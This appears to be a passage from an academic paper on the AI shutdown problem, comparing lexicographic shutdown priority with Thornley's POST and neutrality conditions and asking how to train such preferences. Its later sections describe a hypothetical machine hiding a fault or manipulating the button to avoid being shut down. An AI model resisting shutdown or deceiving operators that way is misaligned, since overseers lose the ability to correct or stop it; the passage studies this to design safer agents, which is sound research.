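The theory of desirable gambles requires neither completeness nor the Archimedean axiom, so a single coherent set can violate both. For example, three numbers can describe the difference between two options: the change in the chance of obeying, the change in score if shutdown comes early, and the change in score if it comes late. The agent accepts a difference if the first number is positive. If the first number is zero, the agent accepts when neither score falls and at least one rises. These judgements satisfy D1 to D4.

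| Difference | Accepts it? | Accepts the opposite? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 2) | yes | no |
| (0, 1, −2) | no | no |
| (0.001, −1,000, −1,000) | yes | no |

The second row makes the agent's preferences incomplete, and the third makes them non-Archimedean. Benavoli and colleagues also note that one can combine incompleteness with lexicographic orders.

The construction treats the shutdown time as a state that the agent's choice does not affect. If the options instead include the chances of early and late shutdown, neutrality conflicts with mixture independence (A4). To see this, assume the agent ranks lotteries with the same shutdown time by expected score. Let C be a lottery with an even chance of early shutdown with a score of 0 and late shutdown with a score of 10. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or C.

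| | Chance of early shutdown | Average score if early | Average score if late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 0.9 | 2 | 8 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 0.3 | 0.50 | 9.36 |
| B or C, by coin toss | 0.7 | 1.29 | 9.67 |

A is better than B at both times, but B mixed with C is better than A mixed with C at both times. This is another instance of Simpson's paradox. A neutral agent prefers A to B but prefers the mixture with B to the mixture with A, which A4 forbids. POST alone does not cause this conflict. Neutrality fits the theory of desirable gambles only if the agent reasons as though it could not influence when it will be shut down.

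### Tiny risks and influence over the instruction

Strict priority is hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose fetching coffee takes a machine out of the building and adds one chance in a million that it will miss a shutdown signal. With a bonus of 1,000 for obeying, that risk lowers expected utility by 0.001, which is less than the coffee is worth, so the machine fetches it. With two layers, where obedience comes first and coffee second, the risk outweighs any number of coffees. Most actions change the chance of receiving a signal at least slightly, so options would rarely tie in the first layer and the machine would hardly ever use the second.

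Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for a rule such as "do not kill", which could stop a machine from ever driving a car. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But preparing for the consequences of shutdown doesn't address the risk that the machine misses the signal. A designer could count only deliberate disobedience in the first layer, but the machine would then have no strong reason to keep its receiver working.

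Their model also treats the instruction as fixed, whereas a real machine may be able to influence it. If someone tells the machine to keep running, it can obey and complete three tasks, for a utility of (1, 30). If someone tells it to shut down, the best it can do is (1, 2). It would therefore prefer to receive the first instruction, and might hide a fault to avoid the second. It would then satisfy S1 to S3 but violate Thornley's condition that an agent should not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an agent might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later. A neutral agent has less reason to do so, because it will not accept a loss to change its shutdown time. Neutrality still allows resistance that involves no loss, but priority for the instruction covers that case, so the two approaches complement each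 other.

Because shutdown instructions take lexical priority, it also matters whose instructions count. When Benavoli and colleagues let the machine defer to a person, they assume that she makes errors about tasks but none about shutdown. This assumption is plausible for a trained operator but not for a toddler in a self-driving car.

### Getting the preferences into a machine

A machine that learns its utility from people's choices may not learn the right layers. If the data do not record which instruction the person had given, the machine will learn to prefer running or shutting down, whichever people preferred more often, and so violate S1 or S2. If the data record the instruction but contain too few examples, S1 and S2 may hold for some tasks and fail for others. Even ideal data could not establish strict priority, because a large enough finite bonus fits any finite list of choices between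 riskless outcomes just as well as strict priority does.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend building the first layer into the system and learning only the second. They do not specify how to implement this. Doing so is straightforward for a program that calculates and compares explicit utilities, but a language model contains no explicit utilities for a designer to edit.

Thornley's proposal at least comes with a training method. He intends POST as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so it would be of little use if it were as hard to instil as the right ones. He expects it to be easier because developers can observe exactly how long an agent runs and so reward it accurately, and because the condition is simple enough that agents may carry it over to new situations. Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared POST with other conditions. Their language models carried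 over much of the randomness to new tasks of the same form, but much less of the neutrality to choices involving probabilities, which matter most for shutdown.
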